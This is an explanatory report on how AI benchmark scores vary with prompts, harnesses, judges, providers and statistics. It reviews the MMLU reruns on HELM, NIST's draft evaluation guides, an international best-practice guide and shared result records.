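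Mai and Liang object in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that this was not a controlled comparison. In 2024 they reran 25 models at Stanford on all 57 subjects, giving every model the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompts. The table shows the scores of seven of these models.

| Model | Developer's score | Stanford's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
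| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.0 | 62.6 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

All eight models that were available only through their developers' own services scored lower at Stanford than in the developers' figures, by an average of 3.1 points. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average, and only four scored lower. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI and Google had tested versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders could not use. Developers may also have picked prompts that suited their own models, and many published too little about their prompts for anyone to check. The differences are large enough to change the ranking, with Claude 2.1 placing sixth of the 25 on the developers' figures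 and 11th on Stanford's.

Even Mai and Liang at Stanford could not give every model the same prompt. Anthropic's service rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that was not laid out as a dialogue, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they told it to give a single letter. They also had to score the letter each model wrote, because many newer services don't supply the probabilities for each option that the original MMLU software used.

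Google, Stanford and another research group tested Gemini Pro on MMLU with the same five-example method and got scores of 71.8%, 70.0% and 65.22%, respectively. Scores can also differ between Stanford's own leaderboards, because HELM Lite uses only five of MMLU's 57 subjects.

### Choices that move a score

Newer models are still sensitive to such choices. These effects all come from tests published in 2025 and 2026.

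| Choice | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answer options | Twelve models in *There Is No Neutral Harness* | Models kept 60% of their accuracy, counting only questions they got right in every order |
| Prompt format | The same twelve models | Models kept 40%, counted in the same way |
| Answer extraction | Strict scoring or a model judge, in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* | Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 10th to 1st |
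| What the harness passes on | Last message or full conversation, for Cruz and Rey-Blanco's MDIA | About 6 points, by their estimate |
| Reasoning budget | Low or medium effort, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld | 33.6% or 57.6% |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, for MDIA | 62.7 or 65.9 |
| Use of repeats | One attempt or all of five, for the best model in CFAgentBench | 67% or 38% |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so we can't infer from them which choice matters most in general. The table leaves out tools, which can change what a benchmark measures. For example, a model with web access may look up the answer, so FrontierCode gives any attempt that does this a score of 0.

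An evaluator can also remove a source of variation by leaving models out. For HELM Arabic, Stanford CRFM switched off reasoning in every model that allowed it and excluded the rest. It gave the models no solved examples, and it replaced the Latin letters for the answer options with Arabic ones because Arabic speakers would use those. Switching off reasoning makes the comparison more even, but the top-ranked model is only the best of those that can work without it. The scores are also for a setting that customers who leave reasoning on would not use, and on some tasks the difference could be as large as the 24 points in the table.

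### Prices, providers and perturbations

An answer that is right in March is usually still right in June, but prices may have changed by then. Suppose the price of model A on the invented scorecard falls by 80%, as the price of OpenAI's o3 did. Its cost per thousand tasks drops from $6.00 to $1.20, which raises its efficiency score from 40 to 88 and its arithmetic mean from 70 to 79.6. A group that tested the three models before the price cut would recommend C, whose mean is 76, and a group that tested them afterwards would recommend A, each correctly at the time.

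A model's response time depends on its provider, and its correctness can too, according to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Providers may reduce the length of text a model can read, or store its parameters less precisely to save memory. Two groups can therefore get different answers from nominally the same model if they use different providers.

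Robustness scores are even harder to compare, because some groups define robustness as resistance to typos and others as giving the same answer in 20 repeated runs. Groups that agree on the definition may still use different perturbations. Scores for explanation quality also vary with the rubric. A model that scores 4.9 out of 5 for clarity under one rubric could lose points under another for leaving out a step.

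If each of the five dimensions had just three common procedures, a scorecard could be filled in 3^5 = 243 ways, and two groups that chose their procedures at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of matching on all five. Averaging the five scores makes these mismatches harder to see, but they still affect the result.

### NIST's draft guide

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

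The draft gives four principles for test design: comparability between models, similarity to real use, control of costs, and getting the best performance out of each model. These can conflict. Tuning prompts to each model makes the test conditions less alike, and realistic tasks usually cost more. NIST also wants evaluators to document their settings, state the uncertainty of their results, consider publishing results for individual questions, and qualify their claims.

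The comment period ended on 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The international guide of July still linked to the draft. The unit responsible for the draft, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November it asked for comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft addresses a different kind of test, one that measures uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do.

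### Should reliability be a separate objective?

The draft of AI 800-2 focuses on capability and adds that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The researchers at Princeton University want NIST to list reliability as a separate objective. They point out that NIST's general AI risk management framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. They also cite aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be.

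The Princeton researchers disagree with the draft most clearly about repeated runs. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, so an evaluator could stop once the average is precise enough. The researchers would require several runs even then, because only repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. They would also have evaluators test robustness and calibration, and report the worst outcomes along with the average.

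Measuring calibration requires a more reliable answer key than measuring accuracy does. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and gives its confidence as 90% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If errors in the answer key cause ten of its correct solutions to be marked wrong, its measured accuracy drops to 80%, and it looks overconfident by ten percentage points. The Princeton group saw this effect in τ-bench. When it removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

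Princeton's case is strong for agents that act without supervision. The main difficulty is that running the original tasks and three altered versions five times each takes 20 times as many attempts as a single run. A small evaluator could do all 20 runs on a random tenth of the tasks, which would take only twice as many attempts as a single run of the whole benchmark. NIST would also have to decide which alterations count, which researchers have not settled.

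### The international guide

The network behind the July guide consists of public institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. It completed the guide, its first, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

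The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. Evaluators should score every model by the same criteria and with the same graders. They should also use the same prompt if they want to know how models respond to it, but they may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the best each can do. By this standard, Google could have used the ordinary method for both Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, or the best known method for each, but should not have mixed the two.

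Adapting prompts risks fitting them to the test questions. The network therefore suggests using two to five of a benchmark's questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This protects against inflated scores but makes the final score less precise. If a model scores 80% on a final set of 50 questions from a 200-question benchmark, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with 5.5 points for all 200. The network says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

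Evaluators should also record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, reasoning effort and sampling settings, and keep complete logs. If a model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

The network's advice for catching a provider that is serving a degraded model looks too weak. It recommends checking that results on the small experimental set roughly match published scores. If a model's true accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60%, it would still get at least four questions right on a five-question set about a third of the time. A check with a hundred questions would be far more informative. Evaluators may also look for faults only when their score is lower than the developer's, which would bias independent results towards the developer's figure.

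The guide mostly covers capability, though it mentions worst-case statistics for assessing risks. It leaves out agents, assessment by experts in a field and the interpretation of results, and it treats cost as an expense of testing rather than a quality of the model. It gives good advice on keeping records but says very little about what to measure when scoring explanation quality or efficiency.

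### Shared prompts and shared records

Some researchers have tried to standardize the evaluation procedure. The Allen Institute for AI introduced OLMES in 2024 and uses it for its OLMo models. OLMES specifies the prompts, solved examples and method of reading answers for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so two groups that follow it should get nearly the same accuracy for the same model. HELM's software offers similar consistency across a wider range of metrics, though it is now in maintenance mode.

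A looser approach lets evaluators test as they like and standardises only how they record the results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format and a public collection of results. The format covers both overall scores and answers to individual questions, and converters import results from HELM and two other widely used test programs.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines this collection with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Along with a score such as "GPT-5, MATH, 0.994", it records which version of the MATH benchmark the score comes from, which part of that version, who combined the results and which metric they used.

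The collection gives an idea of how little outsiders can check:

- 96.5% of the entries lack at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature.
- Only one organisation has reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

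Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of the basic settings and the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of them. Some settings may appear in a developer's own report but not in the collection, so actual reporting could be somewhat better. The 51.9% disagreement rate also comes from the small minority of results with more than one source, and people may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt its score. Even so, if about half of the scores that can be compared disagree, a buyer should be wary of the many that nobody has repeated.

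Records like these can hold scores for any dimension, since each entry includes its metric. But Reuel and colleagues mainly check settings that affect the text a model produces. To repeat a measurement of cost or delay, another group would also need to know the date, price, provider and hardware.

NIST is trying a third arrangement, in which one body supplies the test. Its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation gives developers data that their models have not seen, with common metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Secret data makes it harder to train for the test, but Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise and build on. An organiser could get some of both benefits by publishing the code, the scoring rules and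 a few sample questions while keeping the rest secret.

### How wide should the error bar be?

Two groups can follow exactly the same procedure and still get different scores by chance. NIST's AI 800-3, from February 2026, is about measuring these chance differences. NIST tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a short multilingual version of MMLU. Accuracy on a benchmark's own questions needs different error bars from accuracy on similar questions.

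Suppose that a benchmark has 200 questions. A model always solves 120 of them, never solves 40, and solves the other 40 half the time, so its accuracy is 70%. The variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.16 comes from differences between questions and 0.05 from the model's inconsistency on the same question. With n questions and k runs of each,

variance for the benchmark's own questions = 0.05 / (k × n)

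variance for similar questions = (0.16 + 0.05/k) / n

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Questions | Runs of each | Margin, benchmark's own questions | Margin, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 20 | 0.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |

The formula most evaluators use includes the full variance of 0.21 and gives a margin of error of 6.4 points for a single run of 200 questions. That margin is right for estimating a model's score on similar questions, but twice as wide as necessary for its score on the benchmark's own questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the same thing for real models on GPQA-Diamond.

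The last row is the most useful for someone choosing a model. Running the 200 questions 20 times takes 4,000 answers and leaves a margin of 5.6 points on similar questions. Asking 400 different questions once takes a tenth as many answers and leaves a smaller margin. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency, but new questions reduce the margin more for the same number of answers.

NIST also estimates accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, if p is the chance that the model answers a question correctly,

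log(p / (1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty

This is close to the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it uses single questions instead of whole benchmarks. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve. That assumption lets it get more information from the same answers, and on GPQA-Diamond it gave narrower margins of error than averaging did when estimating performance on similar questions. The reliability of those margins depends on how well the assumption fits the data. A bell curve would fit the invented benchmark badly, because most of its questions are either trivial or impossible for the model. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against their data.

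The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions on the tables task, and more between repeated runs of the same question on the arguments task. An evaluator with money for extra runs would therefore gain more by spending it on the arguments. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models would miss.

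None of these margins covers the choice of prompt, harness or judge. With MMLU's thousands of questions, the ordinary margin on Claude 2.1's score would be under a point, yet the developer's and Stanford's scores differed by five points. NIST's draft AI 800-2 notes that the statistics may leave out such factors. Running the test with several reasonable prompts and reporting the range would give readers a better idea of the uncertainty than a single error bar.

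### The case against uniform rules

If research groups all measured the same things in the same way, their scores would agree more often, but they could all be measuring the wrong thing. For example, similarity to a reference answer is easy to compute and repeatable, but it can rate a wrong Doppler shift above a right one. Once a metric like that is part of a standard, groups have a reason to keep it because they can compare new results with years of earlier ones. The international network warns of a related bias, which is that deciding to automate grading tends to favour qualities a machine can score over the ones people care about.

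Developers also train for whatever the standard rewards, as the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations point out in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different houses according to race. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure, and that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this kind of discrimination. A group could follow every rule about prompts and error bars and still miss it. In the alliance's test, people reading the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

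Needs can differ even for the same task. A company that uses a model to screen job applications may want to miss as few strong candidates as possible, or to advance as few weak ones as possible, and these aims require different metrics. NIST (2026) acknowledged such differences in August when it introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for testing AI systems that users can adapt to their own field. Uniform rules also become outdated quickly. The alliance warns that a test can stop working when a provider retires the model used as its judge, so a standard that names a judge model needs a plan for replacing it.

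These are good arguments against one set of metrics for everyone, but not against common rules for reporting. The alliance itself asks NIST for more requirements, including separate benchmarks for housing, lending and health care. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends general practices, such as defining what a benchmark should measure and analysing the errors, without imposing one metric. An engineering firm could score models on how often they undersize a relief valve, which no general standard is likely to include. If the firm published its prompts, settings, dates, prices and results for each question, another group could rerun the test and find out why their scores differed.
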